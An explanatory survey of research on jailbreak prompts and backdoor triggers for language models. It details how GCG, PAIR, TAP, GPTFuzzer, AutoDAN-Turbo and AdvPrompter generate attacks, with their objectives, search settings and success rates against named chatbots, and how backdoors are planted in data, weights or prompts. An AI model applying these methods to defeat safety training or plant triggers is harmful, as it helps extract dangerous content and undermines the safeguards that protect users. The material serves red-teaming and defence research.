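# Jailbreak prompts and backdoor triggers generated by language models: how they are made and how reliably they work

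## Jailbreaks, backdoor triggers and the measures of success

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, and repeats. Developers train most chatbots built on these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A jailbreak prompt is an input that gets a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. A backdoor trigger is a word, phrase, style or reasoning step that activates behaviour somebody planted beforehand in the model or its prompt. People used to write both by hand, and language models can now write them too.

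### What safety training does, and how a jailbreak gets past it

In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of internet text, and it picks up harmful material in the process. Safety training comes afterwards. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the two usual techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers that people regard as ideal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the main model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Harmful capabilities can survive safety training, and attackers try to recover them.

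*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines the attack in a way that is easy to test. Given a request P that the model refuses, the attacker submits a modified prompt P′ to try to get an on-topic answer to P. The outcome is a refusal, an on-topic answer, or "unclear", which covers replies that misread P′ or wander off the subject. The scheme records only whether the refusal failed, regardless of the answer's quality.

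Wei and colleagues also propose two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. A model is trained to follow instructions and continue text plausibly as well as to be safe, and a prompt can make these objectives conflict. If the prompt demands an enthusiastic opening line, a refusal becomes an improbable continuation of that line. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers a far wider range of text than safety training, so a model may be able to interpret a request in an unusual encoding without having learned to refuse requests in that form. Their attacks based on these two ideas succeeded on all 32 requests that they had adapted from the developers' own red-teaming (the deliberate search for a system's failures). Their controls are arguably better evidence than the success rate, because GPT-4 stopped producing the harmful answers when they replaced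 the enthusiastic opening with a plain greeting.

The explanation has held up as a working hypothesis but is not settled. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the reasons for particular failures as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes the second idea as overfitting, in which safety training fits the attack patterns in its relatively small dataset and misses others. The paper tests this by combining attack techniques that a model already resists when each is used alone.

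### How a backdoor differs

Unlike a jailbreak, which exploits an existing weakness, a backdoor requires someone to plant the weakness first. *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces backdoors to computer vision research from 2017. In the standard example, which Vassilev and colleagues use, an attacker poisons an image classifier so that any image with a small square of white pixels gets a label the attacker chose. Images without the square still get their normal labels, which makes the tampering hard to notice. Triggers for language models can be explicit, such as an inserted word or sentence, or implicit, such as a literary style or a particular sentence structure.

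An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model's training data, its weights (the numbers set during training) or its prompt. The attacker can add poisoned samples to the training data. Vassilev and colleagues mention that some datasets are lists of web addresses, and that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace their content. An attacker who controls the weights can publish a ready-made model that contains the backdoor. In a prompt, the attacker can alter the demonstrations, which are worked examples that show a model how to do a task. The model then imitates the altered pattern although its weights have not changed, and the backdoor lasts only as long as those demonstrations stay in the prompt.

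Jailbreaks and backdoor triggers can overlap. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a planted word or phrase can serve as a universal jailbreak, which makes the model comply with any request. From the outside, such a trigger looks like a very short jailbreak prompt, but it can be distinguished because it should have no effect on a copy of the same model without the backdoor.

### Three origins of an attack

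A person or a language model can write an attack, or a search over tokens can find one. Surveys classify these methods differently. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) treats generation by a language model as a separate class, while *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) groups some of those methods with token search under "optimization". The important distinction for a comparison is who or what chose the words. An attack counts as generated if a language model worded it, even if a person designed the whole procedure, and as hand-crafted if a person worded it.

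Hand-crafted jailbreaks spread through forums soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Many were role-play prompts, such as the well-known "Do Anything Now" (DAN), which tell the model to play a character who doesn't have to follow the model's usual rules. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets, and found 1,405 jailbreak prompts among them. These averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts. Most of the 803 accounts that posted them shared only one, but 28 accounts kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. Five jailbreak prompts reached a 95% success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of the five had been online for over 240 days.

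Token search dispenses with the human author. Earlier attempts had mostly failed against safety-trained models until Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. It leaves the request as it is and appends a suffix, 20 tokens long in their main comparison, which the algorithm adjusts until the model is likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The quantity to minimise is

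$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{*}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

where $x_{1:n}$ is the full prompt including the suffix, and $x^{*}$ is the agreeable opening, $H$ tokens long. The reasoning resembles Wei and colleagues' first hypothesis: after such an opening, the answer itself is the natural continuation.

At each step, GCG uses the model's gradients to estimate how changing a token would affect the loss, and shortlists 256 replacements for each position in the suffix. It then draws 512 single-token swaps at random from the shortlists, computes the true loss for each and keeps the best one, repeating this for 500 steps. To find a suffix that works on many requests, GCG sums the losses over 25 requests, adding each new one only once the suffix works on the earlier ones. On 100 requests not used in the search, a single suffix succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna-7B and 84% against Llama-2-7B-Chat,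 two small open models. AutoPrompt, an older method that chooses in advance which position to change at each step, also reached 98% on Vicuna-7B but only 35% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The loss does not reward sense or grammar, and the suffixes are typically unreadable.

Researchers used one language model to attack another before either GCG or ChatGPT existed. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one model to write questions, a 280-billion-parameter chatbot to answer them, and a classifier to flag offensive replies. This was not strictly jailbreaking, because the chatbot's politeness came from a hand-written prompt and the aim was to find its failures before users did.

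Their simplest method gave the attacker model the start of a list of questions and let it continue. Half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. The researchers then fed successful questions back as examples, fine-tuned the attacker model on them, and finally trained it by reinforcement learning with the classifier's verdict as the reward. That last method drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker model had settled on variants of asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) criticises the method for this repetition, which it calls mode collapse. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, the questions were less repetitive and about as effective and varied as a set written by paid human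 adversaries. However, 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of those from reinforcement learning.

The categories overlap a little in practice. GCG's success on GPT-3.5, for example, came partly from the search and partly from a person. When the suffixes failed, one of Zou's co-authors spent up to 30 seconds rewording each failed request, and nearly all of them then worked.

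### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access sees the model's weights and can compute gradients, as GCG requires. An attacker with grey-box access sees only the output probabilities, which are enough to tell whether a change to the prompt has made a refusal less likely. An attacker with black-box access sees only the text of the replies. The meaning of "grey-box" varies between papers. Yi and colleagues count attacks on output probabilities as white-box, while *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) uses "grey box" for partial knowledge, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights.

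An attacker with only black-box access can still use a white-box method by developing the attack on an open model and hoping it transfers to the target. An attacker model doesn't need this step because it can work from the target's replies alone. For backdoors, these access levels are an incomplete description because they cover only what the attacker can see, and planting a backdoor also requires the ability to change the data, weights or prompt.

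### Measuring success

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases that a judge counts as successful attacks. The judge may be a person, a rule, a classifier or another language model, and its errors directly affect the ASR. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), for example, counts any reply as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of stock refusals.

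ASR@k is the share of requests for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. It can be far higher than the ASR of a single attempt, depending on how the successes are spread across requests, which single-attempt ASR doesn't show. Suppose two attacks each succeed in 10% of attempts. If the first has an independent 10% chance of success on every attempt, whatever the request, its ASR@10 is about 65%, since $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$. If the second always works on the same tenth of the requests and never on the rest, its ASR@10 is still 10%.

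Transfer is an attack's success on a model other than the one it was developed against. The GCG experiments illustrate both measures. Zou and colleagues developed suffixes on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco, then tested them on commercial models of 2023 using 388 requests. The table gives the percentage of requests on which they recorded a success.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
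|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| One suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| At least one of four suffixes works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The bottom row is in effect an ASR@4. One of the four suffixes is the other three joined together, and on GPT-3.5 it reached 79.6% alone, so most of the jump there has little to do with having several tries. PaLM-2 had a looser test than the others because the researchers drew eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any one of them complied. Its 66% may therefore reflect up to 32 replies per request.

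For a backdoor, ASR is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the planted behaviour. It means little without clean accuracy, which is how well the model does its task when no trigger is present. A sentiment classifier that labels every review "positive" would have a perfect ASR for a trigger meant to produce that label, but it would be too inaccurate on ordinary reviews for anyone to keep using.

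Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x_{1:N}) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\right)$$

Suppose a model assigns the four words of "The cat sat down" probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 0.0025, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.0025, or about 4.5, as if each word had been picked at random from four or five equally likely candidates. If the words are shuffled, the probabilities might fall to 0.001, 0.01, 0.002 and 0.005, for a perplexity of about 316. Low perplexity therefore indicates fluent text, but it does not guarantee that the text makes sense, and the value depends on which model computes it.

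### Four senses of "reliable"

The plainest sense is success per attempt, the ASR of a single try.

The same prompt can succeed on one run and fail on the next, because chatbots usually pick their tokens partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. At temperature 0 the model takes the most likely token every time. Wei and colleagues ran their main tests at that setting, then checked at temperature 1 and found that their best attacks remained effective. For generated attacks, unlike fixed prompts from a forum, repeatability also depends on whether the procedure produces another working prompt when someone runs it again from the start.

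The third sense of success is transfer to other models, which can conflict with the first. In one GCG run, the suffix's success on black-box models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, while the loss on the source models kept slowly decreasing. The suffix was apparently overfitting to the source models.

The last sense is whether an attack still works against defences, which include filters on inputs and outputs, further safety training and model updates. A filter that rejects high-perplexity text, for instance, easily catches GCG's gibberish. Forum prompts proved vulnerable to updates. When Shen and colleagues tried their collection on the ChatGPT version of 6 November 2023, about 71% of the prompts had an ASR below 0.1. But changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised their ASR from 0.477 to 0.857. A backdoor also has to survive any fine-tuning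 that the model's next owner may carry out, and Vassilev and colleagues cite attacks in which it did.

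## Attacker models that revise prompts from feedback

Perez and colleagues improved their attacker model by retraining it, or by showing it questions that had already worked. Later methods keep the attacker model's weights fixed and use feedback to revise the prompt during the attack. The attacker model proposes a prompt, the target model answers, a judge scores the answer, and the attacker model uses the result to write the next prompt for the same request. This requires only black-box access to the target. The main constraint is the number of queries, or prompts sent to the target, because providers charge for them and may block an account that sends too many. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of queries used.

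### PAIR

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced the simplest version of the loop, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). A system prompt, or standing instructions, tells the attacker model what content to draw out of the target, suggests a broad approach such as role-play, and gives examples with reasons they might work. Before each new prompt, the attacker model briefly assesses in writing what to improve. The target receives only the new prompt, not the earlier attempts. If the judge finds no jailbreak, the prompt, reply and score go into the attacker model's conversation history, and it tries again.

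PAIR runs many of these conversations in parallel. Chao and colleagues chose 30 conversations of at most three attempts each, or at most 90 queries per request. The success rate is therefore an ASR@90, although a run stops at its first success.

The PAIR evaluation used 100 harmful requests, with the open model Mixtral 8x7B as attacker and the safety classifier Llama Guard as judge. PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests against Vicuna-13B, 73% against Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4. Its success rate was only 4% against Llama-2-7B-Chat, 3% against Claude Instant 1.2 and 0% against Claude 2.1. All of these targets date from 2023 or the start of 2024, so the figures are out of date.

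The averages behind the title's "twenty queries" cover only successful requests. On GPT-4 the average was 23.7 queries. If every failed request used its full allowance of 90, the attack averaged about 58 queries per request and about 121 per successful jailbreak. GCG needed far more, about 256,000 queries per request in the same comparison.

When Chao and colleagues let PAIR's conversations run to 12 attempts, jailbreaks were most likely on the first or second, and further attempts brought diminishing returns. Because a first attempt has no feedback to draw on, much of PAIR's success seems to come from trying many different openings rather than from revising prompts.

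Their other ablations (tests that remove or change one component at a time) used Vicuna-13B as the target. Removing the examples from the system prompt lowered the success rate from 93% to 76%. Removing the self-assessment lowered it to 87%, but this six-point drop may be noise, since the standard configuration scored 93% here and 88% in the main experiment. The approach suggested to the attacker model made a large difference. Role-play alone produced 82 jailbreaks, compared with 88 for the full method, and appeals to authority generally did worst.

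The choice of attacker model also mattered, but larger models did not always do better. Mixtral reached 88% and the much smaller Vicuna 78%, but GPT-3.5 reached only 69%. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's safety training interfered, and that it is harder to make a closed model follow the required output format.

### Branching and pruning

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR into Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). In each round, the attacker model writes four revisions of every surviving prompt, so the revisions form a tree rather than the single chain of a PAIR conversation. A second model, the evaluator, deletes any revision that no longer matches the original request, for example if a request about damaging a road sign has become one about repairing it. Only the remaining prompts go to the target. The evaluator scores the replies from 1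 to 10, and a 10 ends the attack. Otherwise, the ten highest-scoring prompts go through to the next round, for up to ten rounds.

The table compares the two methods on 50 requests, with Vicuna-13B as attacker and GPT-4 as judge. These results are also historical.

| Target | PAIR: success (%) | PAIR: mean queries | TAP: success (%) | TAP: mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56 | 37.7 | 76 | 23.1 |
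| GPT-4 | 60 | 39.6 | 90 | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44 | 47.1 | 84 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 40.3 | 94 | 16.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 81 | 11.3 | 96 | 12.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24 | 55.0 | 60 | 116.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0 | 60.0 | 4 | 66.4 |

TAP clearly improved on PAIR against the GPT models, succeeding more often with fewer queries. The comparison on Claude 3 Opus is less clear because TAP sent more than twice as many queries as PAIR. TAP's parameters allow four prompts in the first round, 16 in the second and up to 40 in each of the other eight, or about 340 in total, compared with PAIR's cap of 90. Some of TAP's advantage on difficult targets may come from being allowed more prompts.

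Mehrotra and colleagues then tested TAP against GPT-4 Turbo with each component removed in turn. Without branching, success fell from 84% to 48%, even though they ran this version 40 times per request and counted a success if any run worked. This version also used more queries on average, 33.1 compared with 22.5. Since 40 separate chains are already a broad search, breadth alone can't explain TAP's results. TAP seems to benefit from using its queries to try variations of the prompts that have scored best so far.

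When off-topic prompts were not deleted, the mean number of queries rose to 55.4 because the target received those prompts too. Success fell to 72%, even though the target saw everything it would have seen before. Mehrotra and colleagues attribute this to the limit of ten surviving prompts per round, since off-topic prompts can fill all ten places and push out those that still make the original request. The drop in success amounts to six requests out of 50, so it is less certain than the increase in queries.

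### Mutating templates that people wrote

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) starts from existing jailbreaks, whereas PAIR and TAP start with only a request and some instructions. It borrows from fuzzing, a software-testing technique that feeds a program many altered inputs to try to make it crash. GPTFUZZER alters templates, which are reusable texts with a slot for the request, and its starting pool holds 77 human-written templates from the internet.

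In each round, GPTFuzzer picks a template from its pool and has ChatGPT alter it in one of five ways: write a new one in the same style, merge it with another, add text at the front, shorten it or rephrase it. The program inserts the request, queries the target and passes the reply to a small classifier that Yu and colleagues trained on hand-labelled examples. Templates that work join the pool. ChatGPT never receives the target's replies, so the feedback only affects which templates are selected. These templates are also less purely machine-written than PAIR's prompts, since adding text at the front leaves the original author's words in place.

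Selection has to balance templates that have done well against templates that have had few chances. A standard rule for this gives each template the score

$$\bar{r} + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n+1}}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is its average reward so far, $n$ the number of times the program has picked it, $N$ the total number of rounds, and $c$ a constant. The second term shrinks each time the template has its turn. In practice the rule still tended to concentrate on one successful template and its descendants. Yu and colleagues therefore arranged the templates in a family tree, reduced the reward for long lines of descent, and sometimes picked a template from the middle of a line instead of the end.

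GPTFuzzer's hardest test used Llama-2-7B-Chat and the 46 questions, out of 100, on which all 77 human-written templates had failed. Each question had a budget of 500 queries. Starting from the whole pool of templates, GPTFuzzer succeeded on 43 questions, with an average of 178 queries. Starting from the five best templates, it succeeded on all 46, with an average of 22. Starting only from templates that had never worked on this model, it still succeeded on 21, with an average of 359. The quality of the starting templates thus greatly affects how many queries are needed, but revising a template that fails as written can still produce one that works.

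A second test was a search for templates that work on many questions, with a total limit of 50,000 queries for all 100 questions. The best generated template succeeded on 60% of the questions, compared with 20% for the best human-written one. Random selection in place of the family tree gave 37%, and the standard rule gave 55%. No single type of alteration matched the full set of five. Merging two templates came closest at 47%, and shortening alone reached 23%.

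Yu and colleagues also tried rewriting without feedback. They had ChatGPT reword the best human-written template five times, using instructions from an earlier attack called Masterkey. The reworded templates worked about as well as the human-written ones. Yu and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the absence of feedback and variety. The comparison can't separate these two causes, but it shows that new wording from a language model is not much of an advantage in itself.

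Once GPTFuzzer has found a template, anyone can use it on a new request with a single query, which makes the large search budgets easier to justify. After a search of 80,000 queries against three models, its five best templates between them succeeded on over 90% of 100 new questions put to Claude 2 and over 60% of those put to GPT-4. PAIR failed completely on Claude 2.1, but the results are not directly comparable because the model versions, questions and judges all differed. GPTFuzzer leaves the wording of the request unchanged, so a simple keyword filter could catch some of its prompts.

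### Stored strategies and persuasion

AutoDAN-Turbo (Liu et al., 2025) carries strategies over from one request to the next, whereas PAIR and TAP carry over nothing and GPTFuzzer carries over finished text. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) describes it as an attacker model and an automated scorer that together discover strategies and reuse them in later attempts. The scorer rates each reply from 1 to 10, and the ratings guide the choice of strategy. In principle, the attack can improve with experience without depending on particular phrases that filters and safety training may have learned to recognise.

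An attacker can also borrow strategies from research on human persuasion. Zeng, Lin and colleagues did this in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024), phrasing harmful requests as appeals that one person might use on another. PAIR borrows from their work and uses three approaches: role-play, appeals to logic and appeals to authority. Chao and colleagues' ablation therefore tests persuasion inside a feedback loop on a small scale. On Vicuna, role-play worked better than appeals to logic or authority.

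That ranking may not hold for newer models. *ADVERSA* (2026) describes a test in which presenting a request as graduate-level research jailbroke both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first attempt. But the test used only one request and did not compare framings systematically.

### Results on newer models

The most recent direct comparison is *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). Each method had ten queries per request and used Mixtral 8x7B as the attacker model, and a separate classifier judged the final replies to 100 requests. The table shows the percentage of successes.

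| Method | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 22 | 2 | 39 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 22 | 4 | 44 |
| TAP | 62 | 15 | 67 |
| Jev-Guided Strategy Bandit | 66 | 19 | 78 |

The last row is Tan and colleagues' own method, whose main novelty is a more informative judge. A single number gives the attacker model little information about what went wrong. Their judge, a model named Jev, estimates the probability that a reply is a refusal, a deflection, a genuine attempt to comply or one of four other types, and it also rates how relevant, specific and complete the reply is. The overall score is the probability of compliance multiplied by specificity, so a vague reply scores low even if it is compliant. For example, a reply that is 90% likely to be compliant but rates only 0.2 for specificity scores 0.18.

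The method runs six conversations in parallel. If a reply complies and beats the conversation's previous best score, the next revision works on the reply's specificity or completeness, whichever is weaker. Otherwise the attacker model switches to a strategy it has not yet tried, and a conversation that has used them all restarts from the best state found in any of the six. On five open models, mostly from 2024, the method averaged 84.4% on the same set of requests, compared with 72.6% for TAP. Since Tan and colleagues changed the search as well as the judge, the better feedback may explain only part of the gain.

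These figures show that Mixtral, the attacker model in Chao and colleagues' main tests, can still jailbreak some commercial models of 2025 and 2026 within ten queries. They don't show the most that each method could achieve, because Tan and colleagues counted only the first ten queries of longer runs, and PAIR usually allows up to 90. The three targets are also the small, cheap models in their families.

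A larger query budget can greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. Soosahabi and Namsani point out that if every attempt has at least some fixed chance of producing a reply that the judge accepts, at least one acceptance becomes almost certain as the number of queries grows. With a minimum of 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one acceptance is at least about 10% after ten queries and 60% after 90. They consider this a basic weakness of defences that only block what they detect. However, PAIR's diminishing returns suggest that the chance per attempt can fall within a conversation.

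*LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of requests related to US crimes, reports that PAIR outperformed TAP on two open models, the reverse of the other two comparisons. PAIR drew highly harmful answers from both Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B in every category of crime, whereas TAP's scores on Gemma-2B stayed near the baseline in most categories. Differences in the targets, the requests or the judge could explain the reversal.

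There is much less evidence on flagship models. The *ADVERSA* test let the attacker model continue a conversation with the target over several turns, but it included only five conversations per target. It produced two jailbreaks of Claude Opus 4.6, one of Gemini 3.1 Pro and one of GPT-5.2. Three of the four came in the first round and the other in the second. PAIR's jailbreaks of Vicuna also tended to come early, but four successes in *ADVERSA* are too few to show much about the effect of feedback.

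### Where the loop fails

An attacker model with safety training may refuse to write the attack. In the *ADVERSA* test, this happened on three turns against Gemini 3.1 Pro and never against the other two targets. The target receives nothing on a refused turn, so Gemini's apparent resistance is partly due to these refusals. Soosahabi and Namsani avoided such refusals in their PAIR runs by using an attacker model with its refusals removed. A more capable attacker model is therefore not necessarily better, and a low ASR may reflect the attacker model's safety training as well as the target's.

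The attacker model can also drift away from the original request. The feedback loop can encourage this because targets readily answer harmless questions. TAP deletes off-topic prompts before they reach the target, while Tan and colleagues check afterwards whether the reply answered only a harmless reading of the request.

Repetition is a third problem. PAIR's performance dropped when Chao and colleagues allowed more than 50 attempts in one conversation, because the attacker model got stuck continuing the pattern in its history instead of using it to improve the next prompt. Short conversations and fresh starts help. GPTFuzzer's templates often repeat expressions and structure from the human-written templates they are based on, and Yu and colleagues concede that it rarely discovers a new kind of attack.

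The most serious failure is that the judge can accept replies that aren't harmful. The loop searches for any reply the judge will accept and usually stops at the first one. Soosahabi and Namsani measured this problem by running PAIR, GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN-Turbo on 50 requests against two older open models, with Llama Guard blocking any output it classed as harmful. The judges inside the loops counted 84 successes across the six combinations of attack and model. Two other language models then checked the replies, with the researchers settling disagreements, and confirmed only 41.

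False successes become a bigger problem as the target becomes more robust. Let $q$ be the share of replies that are truly harmful, $\alpha$ the share of harmless replies that the judge wrongly accepts, and $\beta$ the share of harmful replies that it wrongly rejects. Without an outside filter, Soosahabi and Namsani's formula for the share of accepted replies that are truly harmful reduces to

$$\frac{q(1-\beta)}{q(1-\beta)+(1-q)\alpha}$$

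Chao and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of human annotators and found a false positive rate $\alpha$ of 16% and a false negative rate $\beta$ of 7%. At those rates, if half of all replies are harmful, about 85% of the replies the judge accepts as jailbreaks are genuine. If only 2% are harmful, about 11% of the accepted replies are genuine. A loop that keeps querying a robust target is therefore more likely to end on a false positive than on a jailbreak, unless its judge is far more accurate.

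A defender can exploit the attacker's reliance on feedback. Soosahabi and Namsani replaced blocked outputs with harmless replies that sounded cooperative, and PAIR's judge scored one of these decoys as a successful jailbreak in 43 of 50 runs against Vicuna. The runs ended after 20 attempts on average instead of 45, and none produced anything harmful. Against the same target, AutoDAN-Turbo accepted a decoy in only five runs and found no real jailbreak in the other 45, most likely because the decoys had corrupted the scores it uses to choose strategies.

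A judge can also be too strict for any run to count as a success. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which tests a defence against PAIR, reports that no run reached the usual success score of 10. The paper lowered the threshold to 9, noting that PAIR's scale clearly defines only its two ends, leaving the judge to interpret the scores between them.

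## Models trained to write readable adversarial suffixes

PAIR and TAP start over for each request, so the total computation grows in proportion to the number of requests. An attacker can instead do most of the computation in advance by training the attacker model until it writes working prompts on the first try. Perez and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, but their attacker model could ask anything that drew an offensive reply. Training a model to get an answer to a particular request is harder, especially if that request was not in its training data.

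Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) trained such a model in *AdvPrompter*. AdvPrompter takes a harmful request and writes a suffix of at most 30 tokens to follow it. Like GCG, it leaves the request unchanged, but its suffixes are ordinary English. Some present the request as teaching material. All the target models were from 2023, so the success rates are out of date, although researchers were still building on the idea in 2026.

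### The objective

Let $x$ be the request, $q$ the suffix and $y$ the reply the attacker wants, which is an agreeable opening that restates the request. A good suffix makes this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(x,q,y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\frac{1}{t}\log p_{\phi}(y_t \mid x,q,y_{<t}) \;-\; \lambda\sum_{t=1}^{|q|}\log p_{\eta}(q_t \mid x,q_{<t})$$

The first sum is small when the target, whose weights are $\phi$, is likely to begin its reply with $y$. It is GCG's loss with each token's term multiplied by $1/t$, which gives the first token of the reply its full weight and the tenth token a tenth. Paulus and colleagues added this factor to emphasise the first few words, because they strongly influence whatever the target writes next.

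The second sum is the readability penalty, which measures how improbable the suffix is as a continuation of the request. The probabilities come from a separate model with weights $\eta$, Llama-2-7B without its chat training. The penalty equals the number of tokens in the suffix times the logarithm of its perplexity. Before weighting, a 30-token suffix has a penalty of about 75 if its perplexity is 12 and about 343 if its perplexity is 91,000. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much readability counts relative to success. Paulus and colleagues used 100 for most targets and 150 for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

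GCG would search for a value of $q$ that makes such a loss small, either for one request or for many requests at once. AdvPrompter replaces $q$ with the output of a language model, $q_{\theta}(x)$, and training adjusts that model's weights $\theta$ to reduce the total loss over all the training requests:

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x,y)}\mathcal{L}(x,q_{\theta}(x),y)$$

The suffix can now differ from one request to the next, whereas a universal GCG suffix has to suit them all.

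### Alternating between search and fine-tuning

This loss is hard to minimise by following its gradient, for two reasons. Tokens are discrete, so the loss doesn't change smoothly when one token replaces another. Each token also affects the probabilities of all the later ones, which makes training unstable. Paulus and colleagues compare the problem to a jointed robot arm in which every joint has to compensate for the movement of the joints before it. Telling each joint the correct angle directly is much easier.

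Training therefore alternates between two steps. In the first, a search looks for a better suffix for each training request than AdvPrompter currently writes, building it one token at a time. AdvPrompter proposes 48 possible next tokens, and the program computes the loss for each and keeps four partial suffixes, drawn at random with odds that favour a low loss. Each of the four then gets 48 possible continuations, so every further token takes 192 evaluations, and a full-length suffix takes about 5,600. The search also penalises suffixes that AdvPrompter considers improbable, because a suffix far from its usual output would be hard for it to learn.

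In the second step, the researchers fine-tune AdvPrompter on the suffixes from the search, using standard next-token training. They draw the examples from a store of up to 256 suffixes, giving priority to those that jailbroke the target and had a low loss. The fine-tuned AdvPrompter then generates better candidates for the next round of search.

The search needs only grey-box access because it uses the probabilities the target assigns to the desired reply, not the target's gradients. If a chatbot returns only text, AdvPrompter has to rely on transfer from another model.

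At the settings above, training AdvPrompter for ten passes over the 312 training requests could take up to 17.5 million evaluations. It took about 16 hours on two data-centre GPUs for a target with 7 billion parameters. The trained model then writes a suffix for a new request in one or two seconds without querying the target. GCG and AutoDAN, a token search that also rewards readability (and is separate from AutoDAN-Turbo), needed more than 20 minutes to find a suffix for a single request. If the hardware was comparable, AdvPrompter takes less total time than these searches after roughly 45 requests, even counting its training.

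When Paulus and colleagues used a trained AdvPrompter to propose the candidates in AutoDAN's search, the search ran about ten times faster and had a similar or higher success rate.

### Results on open models

The table gives results on 104 requests that AdvPrompter had not seen in training. Each cell shows ASR@10 followed by ASR@1, in per cent, measured with a keyword rule. The table uses the universal versions of GCG and AutoDAN because a suffix fitted to one request is no use on a new one.

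| Target | AdvPrompter | AdvPrompter, warm start | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 87.5 / 33.4 | 85.6 / 35.6 | 82.7 / 36.7 | 84.9 / 63.2 |
| Vicuna-13B | 67.5 / 19.5 | 74.7 / 23.1 | 81.2 / 29.4 | 78.4 / 23.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 7.7 / 1.0 | 46.1 / 12.5 | 2.1 / 1.0 | 2.1 / 1.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.1 / 54.3 | 95.9 / 58.7 | 99.0 / 46.2 | 86.5 / 51.9 |
| Falcon-7B | 98.1 / 78.8 | 98.3 / 79.1 | 90.2 / 58.5 | 90.3 / 60.8 |
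| Pythia-12B | 100 / 80.3 | 100 / 84.6 | 100 / 96.8 | 100 / 96.4 |

AdvPrompter's clearest advantage, which the table omits, is the low perplexity of its suffixes: 12 on Vicuna-7B, compared with about 91,000 for GCG's. Across all six targets, the highest perplexity for AdvPrompter was 159 and the lowest for universal GCG was about 89,000, so a filter that rejects improbable text would easily tell them apart.

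AdvPrompter's success rates are less impressive. On Vicuna-7B, a single AdvPrompter suffix worked slightly less often than a GCG suffix and only about half as often as an AutoDAN one. GCG was better on Vicuna-13B by both measures. AdvPrompter did best on Falcon-7B, which every method attacked easily.

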